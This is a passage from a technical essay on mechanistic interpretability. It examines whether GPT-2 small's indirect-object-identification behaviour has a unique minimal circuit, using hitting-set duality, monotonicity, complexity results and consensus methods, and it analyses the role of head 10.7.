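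But edges in a chain should not contribute independently. If only the route from the prompt through MLP 0 and head 10.7 to the output mattered, removing any edge would cut it, and the last seven rows of the table would be the same. The rows differ, so the edges must also affect the answer through other routes. The input edge could do so because many later components read from MLP 0, and the output edge could because it carries everything that head 10.7 writes to the output. The value edge has fewer possible routes, since it affects nothing except head 10.7.

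This makes the row for the value and output edges particularly puzzling. Once the output edge is gone, whatever head 10.7 reads from MLP 0 can reach the output only through the few components after the head. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that, on ordinary web text, most of this head's effect on the model's loss went directly to the output. One would expect the value edge to matter little after that route is cut, but removing it lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. Chen and colleagues offer no mechanism for this.

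The paper describes the 31% accuracy as close to chance, but guessing between two names would score 50%. The damaged network prefers the wrong name on more than two-thirds of the prompts. A fixed preference for the first or second name could not produce this, because the prompts are an equal mix of the ABBA and BABA orders, so such a preference would be right half the time. The network must still be sensitive to which name occurs twice, and it now tends to favour that name.

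Removing more edges brings the accuracy back up. Each of the 20 circuits contains the three core edges, and removing a whole circuit leaves the network with an average accuracy of about 46%. The hundreds of other edges in a circuit therefore seem to make the network more likely to choose the wrong name once the core is missing. This is another sign that adding edges can reduce this network's accuracy, which undermines the inference that every IOI circuit must contain two of the three core edges.

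### Splitting the task by the order of the names

Chen and colleagues next tested whether circuits can work without the core. Removing the three edges from the IOI circuits they had already found reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, about what guessing would achieve. When they excluded the three edges from the search itself, they found no circuit that scored above 80%.

When they ran the restricted search on ABBA prompts alone and on BABA prompts alone, however, it found circuits in both cases that performed well with less than 3.5% of the network's edges. They conclude that no edge is intrinsically required, and that the three-edge core looks indispensable "only when IOI is treated as an aggregated task".

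These results are also compatible with the opposite conclusion. Chen and colleagues define the task as the mixture, and they report no circuit for it that lacks all three edges. Circuits that each work for one half need not work for the mixture. Suppose that head f favours the first name, so it adds 1 to the margin on ABBA prompts and subtracts 1 on BABA prompts, and that head s does the opposite. Head r detects the repeated name and adds 2 on both. Then {f} is sufficient for ABBA and {s} for BABA, but f and s together cancel out. Every set that works for both orders contains r, even though neither half of the task requires it.

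The core might serve as r. On ABBA prompts alone, copying the first name gives the right answer, so nothing in the search favors a circuit that identifies indirect objects in general. Running the ABBA circuits on BABA prompts would reveal this shortcut, because only circuits that detect the repeated name would still do well.

Splitting the task may be reasonable, however. Franco and colleagues found that heads in IOI circuits receive different signals depending on the structure of the prompt, so the mixture may combine prompts that the network handles differently. In that case the mixture would be a researcher's category, and a core that appears only for it would reveal little about how the network handles either order. The failure of the restricted search on the mixture is also weak evidence that no circuit exists, because the search could have missed one.

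### A head that works against the right answer

Head 10.7 is an odd component to find at the centre of an indispensable core. In the published IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues classify it as one of two negative name movers, heads that lower the scores of the names they attend to. Replacing its direct contribution to the output made the network favour the right name more strongly.

The simpler 13-head circuit from Wang and colleagues leaves out both negative name movers and still nearly matches the full network's average margin on a mixture of both name orders. Without head 10.7, no information can flow along the value and output edges. The circuit is therefore a counterexample to the claim that mixed IOI requires the core, although Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and left all the MLP blocks intact. If the core is indispensable, it is so only under zero ablation, the condition under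 which Chen and colleagues found it.

The head's behaviour is not specific to IOI. According to McDougall and colleagues, it mainly performs "copy suppression". If earlier components predict a word that is already in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love", and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. They estimate that this mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which introduces a method for identifying what heads do from their weights alone, also classifies both negative name movers as suppressing names.

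In a normal IOI sentence, the name movers are already predicting "Mary" before head 10.7 acts. The head therefore attends to "Mary" and lowers its score, though not by enough to change the answer. McDougall and colleagues found that the head attends more to "Mary" than to "John" mainly because of the name movers' contribution to its query and MLP 0's contribution to its key.

### How three edges could give the right answer

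The three-edge set contains neither of those inputs. It has an edge into the head's value but none into its query or key, which suggests how it could get the right answer.

With no incoming information, the query and keys that direct the head's attention are the same for every word, so the head must attend equally to all positions. It then lowers the score of each word it attends to. If each appearance of a name lowers that name's score by 1, then in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "John" loses 2 and "Mary" loses 1, which leaves "Mary" ahead. The order of the names makes no difference, so this works on both ABBA and BABA prompts.

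This explanation is an inference, and neither paper reports testing it on the three-edge set. The closest evidence comes from McDougall and colleagues, who analyzed the same route, from a word through MLP 0 and the head's value to the output. They calculated what the head would do if it attended to only one word. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended word was among the ten whose scores fell most. Suppression also varies in strength between words, which could explain some of the errors. If the one "Mary" lowered that name's score by 3 points and each of the two "John"s lowered theirs by 1, "John" would end up a point ahead.

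Head 10.7 can switch from opposing the right answer to favouring it when its usual inputs are missing. It was the negative name mover that did so after Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) shows that suppression can also help an intact network. It describes a negative mover head in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, that helps with IOI by lowering the score of the repeated name.

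If the inference is right, the three edges are sufficient in isolation, but the intact network answers in a different way. Zero ablation would have made the trick possible by removing the inputs that normally point the head at the right name. The inference might also explain why the edges recur in all 20 circuits despite the overlap penalty, since a search that penalizes every edge would still keep three that get most prompts right. The accuracy metric would not show the difference, because it only compares the two names.

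Two tests could check this directly. In isolation, the three edges should lower the scores of both names. Their accuracy should also drop to about chance when both names occur twice, as in the prompts with the extra sentence "Mary had a good day". The intact network still prefers the right name about three-quarters of the time on those prompts.

The inference does not explain the damage from removing two edges. If head 10.7 opposes the right answer in the intact network, disconnecting it should help or do nothing. The results from removing the output edge alone and from the 13-head circuit both fit that expectation, but the drop to 31% does not. The pair removals are therefore the best evidence that the core matters in normal operation, but they are also the least understood result in the study. The simplest check would be to zero all of head 10.7, which removes the value and output edges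 along with every indirect route. If accuracy stays high, the 31% probably comes from a distorted signal that the half-disconnected head sends to later layers. If accuracy collapses, the head does something for the intact network that earlier studies missed.

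## Whether stricter criteria leave a single circuit

The three edges at the centre of Chen and colleagues' IOI circuits are enough on their own to get most prompts right, but none of them is individually necessary. A behaviour has a single minimal sufficient set only if the components in that set are individually necessary as well as jointly sufficient. If adding components never hurts performance, this becomes an exact test for uniqueness, but language models don't seem to meet that condition.

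### A test for uniqueness

Let V be the set of all components in a network that performs the task. Assume that adding components to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) calls this property monotonicity. A component is necessary if V becomes insufficient without it. Let N be the set of all necessary components. The network has exactly one minimal sufficient set if and only if N is sufficient.

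To prove this, first suppose that N is sufficient. Every sufficient set contains N, because if a sufficient set S lacked some necessary component v, S would be a subset of V∖{v}. Then V∖{v} would be sufficient by monotonicity, so v would not be necessary. Any other sufficient set therefore consists of N plus superfluous components, so N is the only minimal one.

Now suppose M is the only minimal sufficient set, and take any component v in M. If V∖{v} were sufficient, it would contain a second minimal sufficient set, one without v. So every component of M is necessary, and M lies inside N. Since M is sufficient, N is too.

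The four-head network, where a, b, c and d add 3, 2, 2 and 1 to the margin, illustrates the test. At a required margin of 4, the network can lose any single head, so N is empty and there must be several minimal sufficient sets. At 6, only a is necessary, and it contributes just 3, so there are again several. At 7, a, b and c are all necessary and together contribute 7, so {a,b,c} is the only minimal sufficient set.

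For the edges of GPT-2 small, the test would take 32,492 evaluations, one with each edge removed and one with N in isolation. Trying every set of edges would take 2^32,491 evaluations.

### Sufficient sets and breaking sets

Under monotonicity, every breaking set shares at least one component with every sufficient set. If a breaking set B and a sufficient set S had no components in common, ablating B would leave S intact, and the behaviour would survive.

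Conversely, any set that shares a component with every breaking set is sufficient. If a set T is not sufficient, ablating everything outside T destroys the behaviour, so the components outside T form a breaking set that shares nothing with T. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore exactly the minimal hitting sets of the breaking sets, meaning the sets that share a component with every breaking set but would no longer do so if any component were removed. Likewise, the minimal breaking sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets.

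In the four-head network with a required margin of 4, a group of heads is a breaking set if it contributes more than 4. The minimal breaking sets are {a,b}, {a,c} and {b,c,d}. This list alone determines the minimal sufficient sets, because a sufficient set must include at least one head from every breaking set. A set that contains a covers the first two and needs one of b, c and d to cover the third, which gives {a,b}, {a,c} and {a,d}. A set without a needs both b and c, which gives {b,c}.

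A necessary component is a breaking set with one member. The uniqueness condition therefore means that every minimal breaking set has only one member. It fails when removing a group of components breaks the network but removing any smaller part of the group does not, which is a reasonable definition of redundancy.

The duality comes from research on explaining predictions by their inputs. A "why" explanation is a minimal set of input features that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. A "why not" explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if their values changed. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) built on Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faults and proved that the explanations of each kind are the minimal hitting sets of the explanations of the other kind.

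One of their examples is a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read an item. It predicts "read" for a short item in a new thread by a known author. Changing the length is enough to change the prediction, and so is changing both the thread and the author. The "why" explanations are therefore "short and new" and "short and known author". (The paper lists only the first, but its tree gives the same prediction for the second.)

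Monotonicity is automatic for input features, because fixing another feature can only reduce the number of cases in which the prediction might change. It is not guaranteed for network components. Hadad and colleagues proved a version of the duality for circuits, but only for monotonic tests of faithfulness.

### When adding a component can hurt

The same paper shows how severe the problem can otherwise be, using a toy network that combines six signals with XOR (⊕): v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ = 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂.

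Removing any of the first five signals changes the output, and those five together still compute x₂. The uniqueness test would therefore identify {v₁,v₂,v₃,v₄,v₅} as the only minimal sufficient set, but v₁ alone is sufficient, and so is each of the pairs {v₂,v₄}, {v₂,v₅}, {v₃,v₄} and {v₃,v₅}. The duality also fails, since {v₂} is a breaking set but shares no signal with the sufficient set {v₁}.

The set {v₁,v₂,v₃}, like the heads x, y and z in the first section, fails if it loses any one member but works if it loses both v₂ and v₃. Hadad and colleagues call such a set locally minimal. It is not subset-minimal, because that requires every smaller subset to fail. Under monotonicity, the two definitions are equivalent.

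Language models are probably not monotonic. Removing whole IOI circuits from GPT-2 small did less harm than removing two of the core edges. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much individual MLP neurons and attention channels push the predicted token's logit up or down. Across 18 models, the total downward push was a median of seven times the net contribution. Adding components that push downward could easily make a barely sufficient set fail.

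Half of the uniqueness proof still holds even if adding components can hurt. If the network works without a component v, it contains a minimal sufficient set that excludes v. A minimal sufficient set that includes any such v therefore can't be the only one.

It follows that the three-edge chain from the previous section, which is minimal at a required accuracy of 86%, can't be the only minimal sufficient set for IOI in GPT-2 small, and a better search won't change that. Another minimal set might still be very similar to the chain, because the argument guarantees only that the two differ by at least one edge.

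### Preferring the smallest set

Taking the smallest set is the obvious way to choose among several minimal sufficient sets, but it doesn't always leave a single circuit. It selects {v₁} in the toy XOR network, but in the four-head network four sets tie for smallest. The choice can also depend on whether we count heads or edges, because a circuit with fewer heads may have more edges.

Even a unique smallest set may not be the explanation, because a very small set may reproduce an answer without being a good account of where the answer came from. There is no reason to prefer v₁ in the intact XOR network, since removing any of the other four useful signals also changes the output. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, Oskin found that eight components at one position could produce a prediction when he zeroed all the others there. But 53 components carried 90% of the prediction's net score,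 and the model could not make the prediction when a certain group of 13 was removed.

The duality still helps to prove that a sufficient set is as small as possible. Every sufficient set must overlap every breaking set, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that overlaps all the breaking sets found so far. In the four-head network, suppose we have checked groups of up to two heads and found only the breaking sets {a,b} and {a,c}. The smallest set that overlaps both is {a}, so the lower bound is one head, but {a} is insufficient. Checking groups of three adds the breaking set {b,c,d}, which raises the bound to two. Since {a,b} is sufficient and has two heads, no sufficient set is smaller.

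Hadad and colleagues used this procedure on small image networks, with breaking sets of up to three components. Some circuits found by an ordinary greedy search matched the bound, which proved that no smaller circuit would work but left open whether others of the same size would.

### Reporting the union or the whole family

A researcher could report every component that belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, instead of choosing one set. Under monotonicity, this union is the smallest circuit that meets the completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues, if we judge the criterion only by whether the behaviour survives.

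To see why, suppose a circuit C leaves out a component of some minimal sufficient set M. If we remove every component of C that is not in M from both C and the network, the network still works because it contains all of M, but C fails because it contains only part of M. So a complete circuit must include the union of all minimal sufficient sets. The union is also complete, because if the network still works after we remove components from both, it still contains all of some minimal sufficient set, and so does what remains of the union.

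A stricter criterion restores a single answer, the union of the minimal sufficient sets, which contains every component that can make a difference in some context. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), an input feature belongs to some "why" explanation exactly when it belongs to some "why not" explanation. The same duality holds for components, so this union is also the union of the minimal breaking sets.

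The union shows very little about how the components work together. In the four-head network, the union is {a,b,c,d} whether the required margin is 4 or 8, even though the network can lose any one head and still reach 4 but needs all four to reach 8. For a large language model, the union might include most of the network.

Reporting every minimal sufficient set would preserve this information, but the list can be very long. If a behaviour takes 20 steps and either of two heads can perform each step, there are 2²⁰ (just over a million) minimal sufficient sets. There are only 20 minimal breaking sets, one for each pair of heads. Sometimes the breaking sets are the longer list. If either of two separate chains of 20 edges is enough to produce the behaviour, there are two minimal sufficient sets and 400 minimal breaking sets. Still, researchers who find confusingly many circuits might do better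 to look for breaking sets instead.

### The cost of finding and counting circuits

Both remedies require searches that are probably infeasible in general. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed the problem for multilayer perceptrons, with neurons as components. The table gives some of their results for circuits that need to work on only one input. "Minimal" here means subset-minimal.

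| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a sufficient set of at most u neurons | NP-complete |
| Find a minimal sufficient set of at most u neurons | NP-complete |
| Find a breaking set of at most u neurons | NP-complete |
| Find at most k neurons that meet every sufficient set | NP-hard |
| Count the sufficient sets, or the minimal ones | #P-complete |
| Find a minimal sufficient set of any size | unknown |
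| Find a sufficient set and one neuron it can't lose | polynomial time |

For an NP-complete problem, we can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. NP-hard problems are at least as difficult. #P-complete problems are the equivalent for counting answers. Requiring a sufficient set to work on every possible input makes the problem harder still. The problem is no easier in general for shallow networks, and the researchers also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation to the smallest sufficient set.

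The last row explains why circuit searches return anything at all. If we add components one by one, in any order, to an empty circuit, some single addition must turn failure into success, because the empty circuit fails and the full network works. For the edges of GPT-2 small, a binary search finds such an addition in about 15 evaluations. The resulting circuit is sufficient and contains one component whose removal would make it fail, but it may contain thousands of superfluous ones. Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits quasi-minimal and argue that ACDC is well suited to finding them but much less likely to find minimal ones.

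Finding a set that can't lose any *single* component is also manageable. A greedy search can keep trying to remove each remaining component until no removal succeeds, and the number of evaluations grows at most quadratically with the number of components. Under monotonicity, one pass is enough and the result is subset-minimal. It is harder to find the smallest set or to count the minimal sets. Where monotonicity holds, a researcher could prove with a modest number of evaluations that a circuit isn't the only minimal one and still have no practical way to count the others.

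These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also note that general-purpose solvers often work well on NP-complete problems in practice, so some of these searches may be feasible for networks of moderate size.

### Taking a vote among circuits

Running a search many times and keeping the components the runs agree on takes much less compute, but those components may not form a working circuit. In the four-head network, a appears in three of the four minimal pairs, b and c in two each, and d in one. If each pair gets one vote, a majority vote keeps only a, which is insufficient, and a unanimous vote keeps nothing.

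We could instead run the greedy search from the first section once for each of the 24 possible orders of the heads. Head a appears in 16 of the results, b and c in 13 each, and d in 6. The heads that appear in more than half of the results form {a,b,c}, which is sufficient but has one head too many. The two votes give different answers, and neither is a minimal sufficient set.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) refines the vote by running a search on 1,000 subsamples and leaving out neurons on which the runs are split. Its circuits were smaller and more accurate than those from a simple majority vote over the same number of runs. This is a good way to remove neurons that appear by chance. But if two neurons are interchangeable and each search picks one at random, the runs will be split on both, and the method could discard both and lose a step the behaviour depends on.

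For each prompt, *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) builds one graph of estimated effects between learned features (patterns that a separately trained model extracts from the network's activations) and prunes it with different thresholds. It then keeps only the edges that remain under every setting. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this consensus was about one-fortieth the size of the union of the pruned graphs.

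If each setting keeps everything that a stricter one keeps, the consensus is just the result of the strictest setting. Parekh avoids this by combining strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds in some settings, and doing the reverse in others.

On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer. This shifted the output towards the other answer 57% as much as replacing the activations of all the nodes in the union did. Doing the same with an equal number of random nodes shifted it 20% as much. So the consensus includes features that matter, but 43% of the effect depends on nodes outside it.

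The paper labels edges that appear under fewer than half of the settings as noise. In a blog post about the method, *The Parliament in the Model*, Parekh more cautiously says that unstable edges may belong to redundant pathways. The second reading seems safer, since counting how often an edge appears can't distinguish noise from a redundant pathway. The consensus also depends on which settings are included, as Parekh acknowledges. All of them prune the same graph, so the method can't show whether estimating the effects differently would have given a different circuit.

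### Guarantees for a whole range of inputs

Hadad and colleagues use a stricter method. Their software can prove statements about a network's output for every input in a region, rather than only testing a circuit on samples. Their strongest test requires the circuit's output to stay close to the full network's for all inputs near the given ones, whatever values the ablated components take, as long as those values could arise from inputs in a chosen region.

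Under this test, faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes can't make it fail. This holds if the region for the replacement values includes the region for the inputs, and if the replacements can mix values from different inputs. Roughly speaking, the circuit has already passed with every value that a missing component could have, and putting the component back gives it one of those values.

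In tests of small networks on four image datasets, circuits that passed a test on sampled inputs were faithful throughout the surrounding region in only 9.5–46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits proven to be faithful throughout the region were only about one to three components larger on average. But each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second, and current methods can't handle large language models.

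For a network where this is feasible, it would remove the main obstacle to the uniqueness test, but it would not make the minimal sufficient set unique. The four-head network is perfectly monotonic and still has four such sets at a required margin of 4. A stricter standard can also leave more sets, since the same network has only three at a required margin of 2.

### Asking for the right algorithm

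These remedies concern which components belong to the circuit. Causal abstraction also puts conditions on what those components compute. Changing a variable in the proposed algorithm must have the same effect as changing the parts of the network that represent it.

Several algorithms still passed this kind of test in the small networks studied by Méloux and colleagues. To see how this can happen, suppose that a network adds three numbers by storing x, y and z in separate neurons and summing them at the output. One explanation is that the network first computes x + y, represented by the first two neurons together, and then adds z. If we replace the values of those two neurons with their values from another input, x′ and y′, the output is x′ + y′ + z, as this explanation predicts. Another explanation, that the network first computes y + z, represented by the last two neurons, passes the corresponding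 test. Both correctly predict the output for every such replacement, although the network computes neither sum before the output.

Requiring each variable to correspond to a single neuron would rule out both explanations, but it would also rule out a correct explanation of any network that spreads a variable across many neurons. Causal abstraction is still a much better standard than reproducing the output, because it rules out many algorithms that merely give the right answers. However, it doesn't specify which correspondences between variables and neurons to allow.

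### Trying one test after another

*Which Circuit is it?*, the series of posts that enumerates the subcircuits of a small XOR network, examines how far increasingly strict tests can narrow down the candidates. It focuses on neuron sets 34 and 44, two of those that gave the correct output for all four inputs.

Comparing only inputs and outputs did not settle which subcircuit was better. The author added noise to the inputs and then moved them far outside the training range, for example from (0,1) to (0,10), but neither test clearly separated the two. The differences were larger in a second network, trained with almost no noise, but there subcircuit 44 was more robust to noise, while subcircuit 47 did better on inputs outside the training range.

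The third post, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, used interventions inside the network, which helped somewhat. The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, tested the same two candidates for a more definite answer by exchanging activations between a normal run and a corrupted one. Two of its four scores come from patching the subcircuit and the other two from patching the rest of the network.

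Several subcircuits scored perfectly when the author patched the subcircuit itself. Patching the rest of the network broke the tie, and subcircuit 34 had the highest score on both measures. This supports Wang and colleagues' idea that we should judge a circuit partly by what the network can do without it.

The different sets of edges that connect these neurons were still tied. The author suggests that tests based on activations may have reached their limit here and that the next step is to examine the weights.

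The tie may be due more to the test than to the network. If the test only exchanges the neurons' activations, the choice of edges between those neurons may hardly affect the result. Ablating individual edges in the full network would compare the circuits more directly. The result for number 34 also comes from one tiny network, so it doesn't show that patching the rest of a language model would leave a single circuit.

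### Whether prediction and control require a unique circuit

For many purposes, Méloux and colleagues seem right that prediction and control may not require a unique explanation. Someone who wants a smaller network that still performs the task can use any sufficient set, and someone who wants to switch the behaviour off can use any breaking set. The two kinds of set are not interchangeable, because ablating a sufficient set can leave the behaviour intact, as ablating {a,d} does in the four-head network.

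The difficulty comes when two circuits pass every test so far but imply different results for a new one. Suppose one researcher reports {a,d} as the mechanism and another reports {b,c}. Each pair reaches the required margin of 4. If we ablate a in the intact network, the first account implies failure and the second implies success. The margin is still 5, so the second is right. If we ablate b instead, the first is right.

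A full list of breaking sets would predict both results correctly. But it would apply only to the same kind of ablation, on the same prompts, at the same threshold, so we couldn't use it to predict what happens if we double a head's output. *ScrubID* (Uyar, 2026), a self-published proposal for auditing circuits, accordingly treats a circuit's uniqueness as relative to the family of interventions used to test it.

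If two circuits give the same predictions for every intervention that anyone will ever make, it probably doesn't matter which one we use, but nobody can know that they do. Researchers often want a circuit precisely because they hope to use it to predict what the network will do in situations they haven't tried.

The practical course is to look for an experiment on which the candidate circuits' predictions differ. All of the candidates may be wrong, though. For example, both pairs of neurons in the four-neuron XOR network were wrong on one of the unusual inputs.
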